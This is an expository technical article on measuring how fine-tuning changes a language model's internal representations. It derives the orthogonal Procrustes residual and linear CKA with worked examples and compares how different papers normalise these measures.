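# Procrustes residual, linear CKA and Gram distortion as measures of how fine-tuning changes a language model's representations

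## Comparing a language model's activations before and after fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model that has finished its main training (the base model) and trains it further on something narrower, such as competition mathematics or medical exam questions. The fine-tuned model usually does better on the narrow task, but it often does worse at other things the base model could do. Researchers call this loss forgetting.

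Benchmark scores measure forgetting through a model's outputs. To find out what changed internally, researchers run the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, record the activation vectors, and compare the two sets using the orthogonal Procrustes residual, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) and pairwise Gram distortion. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng et al., 2026) applied all three measures to a collection of fine-tuned models. The measures are based on a distinction between vectors that have moved and vectors whose arrangement relative to one another has changed, which can be defined exactly with a little linear algebra.

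### What an activation is and where to read it

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ can range from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

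An activation is any vector that the model computes while processing a particular text, whereas weights are numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one text to the next. Activations can be read from the residual stream after a chosen layer, from inside attention, or from the MLP output just before the layer adds it to the stream. Inside attention, the model multiplies the stream vector $x$ by three weight matrices to get the query $xW_Q$, the key $xW_K$ and the value $xW_V$, in the notation of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values carry the information it draws. Huang and colleagues read the query, key and value projections and the MLP output in layers 9 and 18. A reading from the residual stream mixes the contributions of all earlier layers, while a module's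 output contains only that module's contribution.

The comparison needs a fixed collection of texts, the probe set. Running it through the base model and stacking the activations from one place in the model gives an activation matrix $X_0$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, one per coordinate. Doing the same with the fine-tuned model gives $X_1$, so row $i$ of each matrix belongs to the same token of the same text. Averaging over the tokens of a text gives one row per text instead. Both models must process identical text, because if each generated its own continuation, the rows would soon stop corresponding.

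### Kinds of fine-tuning, and what they cost

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Either method can adjust every weight in the model or only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a scaled product of two thin trained matrices, so that $W = W_0 + sBA$. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies the frozen matrix by a trained rotation or reflection, so that $W = W_0R$.

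SFT can substantially reduce a model's general ability. When Huang and colleagues applied SFT to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, its average score in mathematics rose from 35.30% to 50.63%, but its average on three general benchmarks, covering instruction following, factual questions and reasoning, fell from 46.97% to 34.22%. With RLVR instead of SFT, the general average rose by 1.71 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT also caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, although the model learned science questions faster with SFT.

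How much a model forgets during SFT can depend on the training settings, though. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools under two settings. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches ended 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. A measure of internal change therefore has to be compared with the forgetting in the same training run.

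### The linear algebra

Four points in the plane are enough to show every definition. Treat them as a tiny activation matrix with $n=4$ and $d=2$:

$$X_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Centring subtracts the mean row $\bar x$ from every row, which removes any shift common to all rows. In matrix form, $\tilde X = X-\mathbf{1}\bar x$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The four points already have mean $(0,0)$, so centring doesn't change them.

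The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\|X\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{ij}x_{ij}^2}$. For the four points, it is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$.

Singular values describe how a matrix's size is spread over perpendicular directions. Every matrix factors as $X=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\Sigma$ has the non-negative singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ on its diagonal. The four points have $\sigma_1=\sqrt8\approx2.83$ along the horizontal axis and $\sigma_2=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ along the vertical one. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm ($8+2=10$). The sum of the singular values themselves is the nuclear norm, $\|X\|_*=\sum_k\sigma_k$, which is about 4.24 here.

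An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix $R$ with $R^\top R=I$. Multiplying every row by $R$ rotates or reflects the points about the origin and preserves all lengths and angles. An isometry is any map that preserves all distances between points. In Euclidean space, it is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift, written as $x\mapsto xR+b$.

The Gram matrix $G=XX^\top$ is the $n\times n$ table of inner products between rows, $G_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$. For the four points,

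$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4&0&0\\-4&4&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal holds squared lengths, and the other entries combine lengths with angles. Distances follow from the same table, because $\|x_i-x_j\|^2=G_{ii}+G_{jj}-2G_{ij}$.

Everything later depends on one fact about this table. Two matrices of the same shape have the same Gram matrix exactly when one is an orthogonal transform of the other:

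$$X_1X_1^\top=X_0X_0^\top\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad X_1=X_0R\ \text{ for some orthogonal } R.$$

If $X_1=X_0R$ for an orthogonal matrix $R$, the two Gram matrices are equal, because $X_1X_1^\top=X_0RR^\top X_0^\top=X_0X_0^\top$. The converse follows from the eigenvalue decomposition of the shared Gram matrix, $G=U\Sigma^2U^\top$, and *Calculating the symmetry number of flexible sphere clusters* (2018) proves it the same way for clusters of spheres. The Gram matrix determines the singular values and permits the same choice of $U$ for both matrices, so only $V$ can differ. We can therefore write $X_0=U\Sigma V_0^\top$ and $X_1=U\Sigma V_1^\top$, completing $V_0$ and $V_1$ to full orthogonal matrices where necessary. Then $X_1=X_0V_0V_1^\top$, and $V_0V_1^\top$ is orthogonal.

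The Gram matrix determines a set of points up to rotation and reflection. If both sets of points are centred first, equal Gram matrices mean that all pairwise distances agree, so the two sets differ by at most an isometry.

### Moving without changing shape

Rotating the four points a quarter turn anticlockwise moves $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ to $(0,-2)$, $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. The difference is large relative to the original, with $\|X_1-X_0\|_F/\|X_0\|_F=\sqrt{20}/\sqrt{10}\approx1.41$, but the distances between the points and the Gram matrix are unchanged.

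Pointwise movement is how far each vector has moved from its old position. Non-isometric distortion is a change in the distances or angles between the points, which no rotation, reflection or shift can undo. The quarter turn causes pointwise movement but no non-isometric distortion.

The simplest measures of change register only movement. Huang and colleagues list a raw residual, an angular drift and a norm drift among their secondary diagnostics, as controls for separating movement from distortion, without giving formulas. With $a_i$ for row $i$ of $X_0$ and $b_i$ for row $i$ of $X_1$, the natural definitions are

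$$\text{raw residual}=\frac{\|X_1-X_0\|_F}{\|X_0\|_F},\qquad \text{angular drift}=\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_i)\bigr),$$

$$\text{norm drift}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\bigl|\|b_i\|-\|a_i\|\bigr|}{\|a_i\|}.$$

These are closely related. For a single row,

$$\|b_i-a_i\|^2=\bigl(\|b_i\|-\|a_i\|\bigr)^2+2\|a_i\|\|b_i\|\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_i)\bigr),$$

so the raw residual combines a change of length with a change of direction, and the two drifts report them separately. All three formulas pair a row with its own earlier version. None of them contains a term for two different rows, and that is the whole of their weakness.

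A second change to the four points shows how severe the problem can be. It rotates the first and third points a quarter turn anticlockwise, as before, but the second and fourth a quarter turn clockwise. The first two points both land on $(0,2)$, and the last two on $(-1,0)$.

| | Quarter turn of all four | Two turned each way |
|---|---|---|
| Raw residual | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Angular drift | 1 | 1 |
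| Norm drift | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between points 1 and 2 (before: 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Distance between points 3 and 4 (before: 2) | 2 | 0 |

If the rows were activations for four texts, the second change would have made two pairs of texts indistinguishable at that place in the model. Yet the movement measures have the same values for this change as for a harmless-looking rotation. Centring first lowers the raw residual to 1.22 for the second change, so the more destructive change then has the smaller residual.

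Published work on fine-tuning still relies on measures of this kind, especially angular drift. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an average cosine distance of about 11% under SFT and near 5% under self-distillation, for names and other entities held out of the training. This distance doesn't show whether the vectors reorganised or shifted together, so the paper used a separate measure of each vector's neighbourhood to argue that they had reorganised. In *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), the amount of movement was a poor guide to how much the outputs changed. Adding a training objective to a diffusion language model moved its hidden states farther from the base than ordinary fine-tuning did, but largely preserved the base model's outputs on held-out text.

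*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a coarser measure, the distance between the mean hidden states of the base and tuned models. This distance is zero for the quarter turn, although every point has moved. It measures only the shift in the mean, which is the part of the change that centring removes.

### Two models that start in the same coordinates

Many similarity measures are meant for comparing networks that started from separate random weights, rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. Coordinate 17 of one such network has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers typically assume the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so most measures ignore the order of the columns. The residual stream's coordinates are even more arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues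 point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Subtracting one independent network's activations from another's would therefore mostly measure an arbitrary difference in orientation.

A fine-tuned model begins as a copy of the base model, so $X_1=X_0$ before the first training step, and the two often stay close. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activations were still highly aligned by cosine similarity after substantial SFT. It therefore makes sense to subtract one set of activations from the other. *Delta Activations* (2025) uses the difference $h^f(x)-h^{\text{base}}(x)$ on shared inputs as a fingerprint of what a fine-tuned model learned.

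*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides the best evidence that the raw difference carries meaning. It studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, averaging the difference in the middle layer over 10,000 ordinary texts at each of the first five token positions. Adding the averaged difference, suitably scaled, to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the 10,000 texts were unrelated to that data. An AI agent given these results did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect, so the effect may be much weaker in broader fine-tuning.

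That averaged difference is a shift common to all rows from one token position, and centring those rows removes it. The Procrustes residual and linear CKA both start from centred matrices, so they discard this shift, even though it can be used to identify what the model was trained on.

Rotations need the same care. The equivalence that Elhage and colleagues describe holds only if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream is rotated to match. If fine-tuning rotates the activations in layer 9 but leaves the later layers unchanged, those layers receive inputs in coordinates that don't fit their weights, and whether this does any harm has to be tested. For Klabunde and colleagues, which changes count as "no change" depends on the case. In their example, word vectors have an axis running from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation would destroy the meaning of that axis. Huang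 and colleagues disregard rotations because they preserve inner products, distances and angles, which makes large movement "not necessarily destructive". For a fine-tuned model, disregarding rotations is a choice, because the original coordinates are still available for comparison. Anyone who makes that choice can also report the raw residual on the same centred matrices, so that a large rotation is still recorded.

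## The orthogonal Procrustes residual

Turning all four points the same way moved them exactly as far as turning two one way and two the other, but only the first change was a rotation. The orthogonal Procrustes residual distinguishes these cases. It is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting the fine-tuned activations to fit the base activations as closely as possible.

The problem of finding the best rotation comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to match two tables showing how strongly each test in a battery depended on each of several hidden factors. It is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims, or cut off their limbs, to make them fit his bed. Ten Berge credits the solution to five publications between 1952 and 1966, and people now usually cite the last of them, by Peter Schönemann. Unlike Bert Green's 1952 method, Schönemann's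 works on matrices whose columns aren't linearly independent. Activations need this when their matrix has fewer rows than columns, because its columns then can't be independent.

### Deriving the best rotation

The task is to find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\|X_1R-X_0\|_F$. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix $A$ equals $\operatorname{tr}(A^\top A)$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Expanding the square gives

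$$\|X_1R-X_0\|_F^2=\|X_1R\|_F^2+\|X_0\|_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}(R^\top X_1^\top X_0).$$

Rotation preserves lengths, so $\|X_1R\|_F=\|X_1\|_F$ and only the last term depends on $R$. Minimising the error therefore means maximising the trace, which is the sum of the inner products between each rotated row and the corresponding row of the base model.

Write $M=X_1^\top X_0$, a $d\times d$ matrix, and take its singular value decomposition $M=U\Sigma V^\top$. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so

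$$\operatorname{tr}(R^\top U\Sigma V^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,V^\top R^\top U)=\sum_k\sigma_k Z_{kk},\qquad Z=V^\top R^\top U.$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum can't exceed $\sum_k\sigma_k$. It reaches that limit when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which happens when

$$R^*=UV^\top.$$

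The largest possible trace is thus the nuclear norm of $M$, and the smallest possible squared error is

$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\|X_1R-X_0\|_F^2=\|X_0\|_F^2+\|X_1\|_F^2-2\|X_1^\top X_0\|_*.$$

The order of the two matrices in $M$ matters for $R^*$. Decomposing $X_0^\top X_1$ instead swaps $U$ and $V$, so the formula $UV^\top$ returns the inverse rotation. The same mistake appears in a lemma in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021), which states the solution as $UV^\top$ although its proof correctly derives $VU^\top$ for the paper's matrix order. The nuclear norm is the same in either order, so the residual formula still gives the correct error. A programmer can therefore detect the mistake by applying the computed rotation and comparing the resulting error with the formula's value.

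For the quarter turn of the four points, $M$ has singular values 8 and 2. The smallest squared error is $10+10-2(8+2)=0$, as expected for a pure rotation. When two points turn one way and two turn the other, centring leaves the rows $(0.5,1)$, $(0.5,1)$, $(-0.5,-1)$ and $(-0.5,-1)$, and every entry of $M$ is zero. The squared error is then $10+5-0=15$, and no rotation can reduce it.

### The form used for fine-tuned models

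Huang and colleagues centre both matrices and divide the remaining error by the size of the base activations:

$$d_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\min_{R^\top R=I}\|X_1R-X_0\|_F}{\|X_0\|_F+\epsilon}.$$

The formulas below omit the tiny constant $\epsilon$, which only prevents division by zero, and assume that $X_0$ and $X_1$ are already centred. For any rotation, the best shift makes the two means equal, so centring first and then rotating finds the best fit among all isometries. The residual is 0 for the quarter turn and $\sqrt{15/10}\approx1.22$ for the change that merged pairs of points.

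Two ratios determine its value. One is the relative size of the fine-tuned activations, $c=\|X_1\|_F/\|X_0\|_F$. The other is the nuclear norm of $M$, scaled by the sizes of both matrices:

$$\rho=\frac{\|X_1^\top X_0\|_*}{\|X_1\|_F\,\|X_0\|_F}.$$

This $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $X_0$ and the best-rotated $X_1$, with each whole matrix treated as one long vector. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when the two sets of points have the same shape, whatever their sizes. Dividing the smallest squared error by $\|X_0\|_F^2$ gives

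$$d_{\text{proc}}^2=1+c^2-2c\rho=(1-c)^2+2c(1-\rho).$$

The term $(1-c)^2$ depends only on overall size, and $2c(1-\rho)$ is zero when the shapes match. The change in a single row split the same way earlier, into a change of length and a change of direction.

Suppose fine-tuning makes every centred activation 50% longer and does nothing else. Then $c=1.5$, $\rho=1$ and the residual is 0.5. A second model, whose activations keep their overall size ($c=1$), has the same residual if $\rho=0.875$, because the squared residual is $2(1-0.875)=0.25$. Only the first model preserves the angles between the centred vectors.

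Huang and colleagues interpret a large residual as non-isometric distortion. This is correct for both models, because growth changes distances and so is not an isometry. A large residual is weaker evidence that texts have changed position relative to one another, which is the change the paper links to forgetting.

A residual below 1 limits both causes. Since neither term can be negative, $|1-c|\le d_{\text{proc}}$. Rewriting the formula as $(c-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2$ shows that $\rho\ge\sqrt{1-d_{\text{proc}}^2}$. Huang and colleagues report an average residual of 0.164 for full fine-tuning at the MLP output of layer 18. In a model with that residual, activations have grown or shrunk by at most 16.4%, and $\rho$ is at least 0.986. The average at the same place is 0.438 for PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initializes its added matrices from the dominant singular directions of the original weights.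 A residual of 0.438 is compatible with 44% growth and no change of shape, or with no growth and a $\rho$ of about 0.90. Reporting $c$ with the residual would distinguish these cases and requires no extra computation.

For a fixed $\rho<1$, the residual is smallest at $c=\rho$, so some shrinkage of the activations lowers it. With $\rho=0.8$, a model that keeps its overall size has a residual of 0.63, and one whose activations also shrink by a fifth has a residual of 0.60. If every activation collapsed to a single point, the residual would be 1, which is less than the 1.22 for the four points that merged into two pairs. Residuals near or above 1 are therefore a poor basis for ranking models by damage.

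### Six numbers for one pair of matrices

Other papers use a different divisor or none, and another change to the four points shows how much the choice matters. Multiplying every vertical coordinate by 4 moves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ to $(0,4)$ and $(0,-4)$ and leaves the other two points in place. The squared norm rises from 10 to 40, so $c=2$. The matrix $M$ has singular values 8 and 8, so $\rho=16/(\sqrt{40}\sqrt{10})=0.8$.

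| Convention | Formula | Range | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the base norm | $\sqrt{1+c^2-2c\rho}$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 1.34 |
| Divide by the fine-tuned norm | $\sqrt{1+1/c^2-2\rho/c}$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 0.67 |
| Scale both matrices to norm 1 | $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ | 0 to $\sqrt2$ | 0.63 |
| Also fit a scale factor | $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Angle, in radians | $\arccos\rho$ | 0 to $\pi/2$ | 0.64 |
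| Similarity | $\rho$ | 0 to 1 | 0.80 |

The top two rows differ only in which model is the reference. Dividing by the base norm is natural for fine-tuning because the base model comes first and is the same for every method compared. However, this makes the measure asymmetric, so swapping the two models changes the result by a factor of $c$.

Scaling both matrices to norm 1 removes the asymmetry, and any information about overall growth along with it. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, uses this version to compare models before and after training, at seven depths in each network. A uniform 50% growth scores 0 there and 0.5 in the form used by Huang and colleagues. The two versions are related by

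$$d_{\text{base}}^2=(1-c)^2+c\,d_{\text{unit}}^2,$$

so they agree when the overall size is unchanged, and nobody can convert one into the other without knowing $c$. They can even rank two models in opposite orders. A model with $c=1.5$ and $\rho=1$ has the larger residual when the base norm is the divisor (0.5 against 0.32 for a model with $c=1$ and $\rho=0.95$), but the smaller one when both matrices have norm 1 (0 against 0.32).

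Whether to discard growth depends on where the activations come from. If every query vector in an attention module becomes 50% longer, the scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another also grow by 50%, and attention becomes more concentrated. In the residual stream, most transformers rescale each vector before it enters the next module, so uniform growth of the whole stream at that point has little effect on that module's input. For the module outputs that Huang and colleagues analyze, keeping the growth term is safer.

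Unit scaling is useful because *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations means their best linear readouts produce similar outputs on average. Similar outputs don't imply a small distance, because the Procrustes distance is the stricter comparison. The guarantee covers readouts fitted separately to each representation, so a fine-tuned model's later layers, with the weights they have, may not be able to extract information that a new readout could.

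We can also fit a scale factor $s$ by minimising $\|sX_1R-X_0\|_F$ over both $s$ and $R$. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, traces this extension to a 1970 paper by Schönemann and Carroll. The best $R$ stays the same, and setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s^*=\rho/c$. In the example, $s^*$ is 0.4, although a factor of 0.5 would make the two norms equal. The fitted factor is smaller because shrinking a badly fitting shape below the other's size reduces the squared error.

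Williams and colleagues use two forms, both of which are mathematical distances. They therefore satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The first form is the undivided error $\min_R\|X_1R-X_0\|_F$, which they call the Procrustes size-and-shape distance. It is 4.24 for the example. The second is the angle $\arccos\rho$. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) relates this angle to the Procrustes distance between matrices scaled to norm 1, and the whole family to distances between Gram matrices.

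The simpler quantity $1-\rho$ fails the triangle inequality. It can be 0.134 for each of two successive 30-degree changes but 0.5 for the combined 60-degree change, which is more than their sum. Williams and colleagues found at least one such failure for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image-recognition networks. These failures don't affect a single comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but they matter when someone clusters many fine-tuned models or adds up changes over successive checkpoints of one training run. For successive checkpoints, every distance can be divided by the base norm, because dividing them all by the same number preserves the inequality.

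Papers also differ in how they turn the residual into a similarity score. *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines "Procrustes similarity" as 1 minus half the squared unit-norm residual, which equals $\rho$, or 0.80 here. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead divides the unsquared error by one matrix's norm and subtracts the result from 1. For the stretched points, that score is 0.33 if the divisor is the fine-tuned norm and −0.34 if it is the base norm. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) treats the Procrustes distance as an angle and converts it into a score from 0 to 1. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that some work reports the squared distance.

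Readers therefore can't compare "Procrustes" values from different papers until they have checked the centring, the divisor and the exponent. CKA has the same problem in practice. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) collected implementations from the code published with research papers and found variants of CKA that shared a name but gave different scores for the same two datasets. Procrustes values are easier to make comparable, since $c$ and $\rho$ are enough to compute every row of the table.

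### How much of the movement is rotation

Huang and colleagues include "Procrustes improvement" among their secondary diagnostics, again without a formula. The natural meaning is the gap between the raw residual, which compares the centred matrices as they stand, and the residual after the best rotation. Let $\tau=\operatorname{tr}(X_1^\top X_0)/(\|X_1\|_F\|X_0\|_F)$ be the cosine between the two matrices before any rotation. The squared raw residual then splits into three non-negative parts:

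$$\frac{\|X_1-X_0\|_F^2}{\|X_0\|_F^2}=\underbrace{(1-c)^2}_{\text{size}}+\underbrace{2c(1-\rho)}_{\text{shape}}+\underbrace{2c(\rho-\tau)}_{\text{rotation}}.$$

The Procrustes residual keeps the size and shape parts. The rotation part is the improvement in squared form, and dividing it by the left-hand side gives the share of squared movement that a rotation or reflection accounts for:

$$\text{share}=1-\frac{d_{\text{proc}}^2}{d_{\text{raw}}^2}.$$

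The quarter turn has $c=1$, $\rho=1$ and $\tau=0$, so the raw squared residual is 2 and the share is 100%. The two-way turn and the vertical stretch both have a share of 0%, because no rotation fits them better than leaving the points alone. Improvement can also reasonably be defined as the difference between the unsquared residuals, but those differences don't add up with the other parts. If alignment lowers the residual from 0.5 to 0.4, the improvement is 0.1, which is 20% of the raw residual, while the share is 36% of the squared movement. Anyone reporting an improvement should say which of these it is.

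A high share means that most of the recorded movement was a common rotation, but the later layers may not work correctly on the rotated representations. If the raw residual is tiny, a low share doesn't imply much damage.

The Procrustes residual may still have a simple description. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compares a model's activations under different prompts by fitting increasingly flexible maps, from a shift, to a rotation or reflection, to separate rescaling of each aligned axis, and finally to general linear and nonlinear maps. Rescaling the axes improved the fit, but general linear and nonlinear maps did clearly better, especially in later layers. These changes came from prompts rather than training, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to fine-tuning. But fitting the same maps between the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version would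 show whether the residual is mostly stretching along a few directions.

It can also matter which directions the residual lies in, because the Frobenius norm weights every direction in activation space equally, however little the model uses it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned separately trained language models with a rotation, and the remaining error at layer 8 was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Yet 93% of that error lay outside the ten directions in which the target varied most, and 68% to 74% lay outside the top fifty. More flexible maps didn't improve retrieval between the models. The paper concludes that a large residual can be functionally irrelevant if it lies in directions the model doesn't use. But it measured variance, and a later layer can use a direction in which activations vary little. Fine-tuned models, unlike these, also start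 from shared weights, so their residuals may be distributed differently. An analyst can check by projecting $X_1R^*-X_0$ onto the leading singular directions of $X_0$ and recording how much of the squared error falls on each.

### Rotations only, or reflections too

The minimum above is taken over all orthogonal matrices, including reflections. Classical shape analysis often allows only rotations, the orthogonal matrices with determinant $+1$, because a left hand and a right hand count as different shapes. Williams and colleagues allow reflections in their rotation-invariant metrics, as do Huang and colleagues.

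Excluding reflections changes the answer only when $UV^\top$ has determinant $-1$. The best pure rotation then reverses the direction with the smallest singular value, $\sigma_d$, because this adds the least squared error, $4\sigma_d$. Swapping $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in the four-point example is a reflection, so the residual is 0 with reflections allowed and $\sqrt{8/10}\approx0.89$ without them.

For language models, allowing reflections as well as rotations almost never affects the residual, because the smallest singular value is usually negligible in a space of thousands of dimensions. It is exactly zero when the probe set has no more rows than the activations have columns, because $n$ centred rows span at most $n-1$ directions. Flipping one of the unused directions then turns any reflection into a rotation without moving any points.

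### Computing it for wide models

Forming $M$ takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations, and decomposing it takes on the order of $d^3$. At $d=5{,}120$, $M$ has about 26 million entries and takes up 210 megabytes in double precision, which an ordinary workstation can easily handle. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) computed alignments at this width for 26,074 text sequences, fitting the activations of smaller language models to those of a 12-billion-parameter model. Widths in the tens of thousands are harder, since doubling $d$ multiplies the number of operations in the decomposition by eight.

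When $X_0$ and $X_1$ have fewer rows than columns, the residual can be computed exactly with less work. Factor $X_0^\top=Q_0T_0$ and $X_1^\top=Q_1T_1$, where $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ have $n$ perpendicular unit columns and $T_0$ and $T_1$ are $n\times n$. Then $M=Q_1T_1T_0^\top Q_0^\top$, and its nonzero singular values are those of the small matrix $T_1T_0^\top$. For Billa's 290 probe texts, this means decomposing a $290\times290$ matrix instead of one whose size depends on the model's width. With so few rows, however, a rotation with many free dimensions can fit the sample too well and make the residual misleadingly low. The small sample also leaves $R^*$ undetermined in every direction it doesn't reach. The residual is still unique, but that $R^*$ is not suitable for activations from other texts.

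Rounding is a problem when the two models are very close, because the closed formula subtracts nearly equal numbers. A residual of 0.0001 corresponds to a relative squared error of $10^{-8}$, which is below the resolution of single-precision arithmetic, and the computed value can be negative. Forming $R^*$ and measuring $\|X_1R^*-X_0\|_F$ directly, in double precision, avoids this.

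## Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)

The Procrustes residual compares two sets of activations by first rotating one onto the other. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't need this step because it compares the two Gram matrices, which stay the same when the activations are rotated. The result is a similarity between 0 and 1, so a lower score means a larger change.

### Two formulas for one number

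Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be centred, with Gram matrices $G_0=X_0X_0^\top$ and $G_1=X_1X_1^\top$. The inner product of two matrices, $\langle A,B\rangle$, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that linear CKA has two equal forms:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle G_0,G_1\rangle}{\|G_0\|_F\,\|G_1\|_F}=\frac{\|X_1^\top X_0\|_F^2}{\|X_0^\top X_0\|_F\,\|X_1^\top X_1\|_F}.$$

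To see that the numerators match, write the inner product as a trace and move the last factor to the front:

$$\langle G_0,G_1\rangle=\operatorname{tr}(X_0X_0^\top X_1X_1^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(X_1^\top X_0X_0^\top X_1)=\|X_1^\top X_0\|_F^2.$$

The same step with $X_1=X_0$ gives $\|G_0\|_F=\|X_0^\top X_0\|_F$, so the denominators match too. $X_1^\top X_0$ is the matrix $M$ from the Procrustes problem. Procrustes alignment uses the sum of the singular values of $M$, and CKA uses the sum of their squares.

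The first form needs two $n\times n$ matrices and on the order of $n^2d$ operations, while the second needs three $d\times d$ matrices and on the order of $nd^2$ operations. The first therefore takes less memory and computation when $n<d$, as with a probe set of a few hundred texts, and the second takes less for long lists of tokens. With 100,000 tokens and $d=4{,}096$, each $n\times n$ matrix would take up 80 gigabytes in double precision, but each $d\times d$ matrix only 134 megabytes.

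Each of the $d\times d$ matrices is a sum over rows, so a program can also build them batch by batch and still get an exact result. Averaging separate CKA scores from small batches gives only an approximation. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) found that standard approximations of this kind were off by 0.01 to 0.1 with batches of 100 rows.

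For the four points used earlier, $X_0^\top X_0$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the vertical coordinates by 4 changes these entries to 8 and 32, while $X_1^\top X_0$ has 8 and 8. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{8^2+8^2}{\sqrt{8^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{8^2+32^2}}=\frac{128}{272}\approx0.47.$$

The quarter turn scores 1. The change that merged two pairs of points scores 0, because $X_1^\top X_0$ is then zero.

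### What the cosine leaves out

If we write the $n^2$ entries of each Gram matrix as a vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is never negative, because its numerator is a squared norm. It equals 1 exactly when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Since two representations have the same Gram matrix exactly when they differ by an orthogonal transformation, this means that $X_1=sX_0R$ for some positive scale $s$ and orthogonal $R$.

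A score of 1 therefore means that the two sets of points are the same up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. CKA ignores scale because it divides by the norms. The Procrustes residual also ignores rotation, reflection and shift, but not scale, so uniform growth of 50% gives a residual of 0.5 and leaves CKA at 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) equivalently describes linear CKA as depending only on the two tables of pairwise distances, each up to an overall rescaling.

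Centring can change the score a great deal. Suppose the original four points and the merged ones all lay 10 units further to the right. Every entry of both Gram matrices would then be between 64 and 144, and the uncentred cosine would be 0.98, although the score after centring would still be 0.

Unequal stretching does lower CKA, as the value of 0.47 shows, and so does rescaling single tokens. For example, doubling the length of the first point, from $(2,0)$ to $(4,0)$, lowers CKA to 0.94, although every point keeps its direction from the origin.

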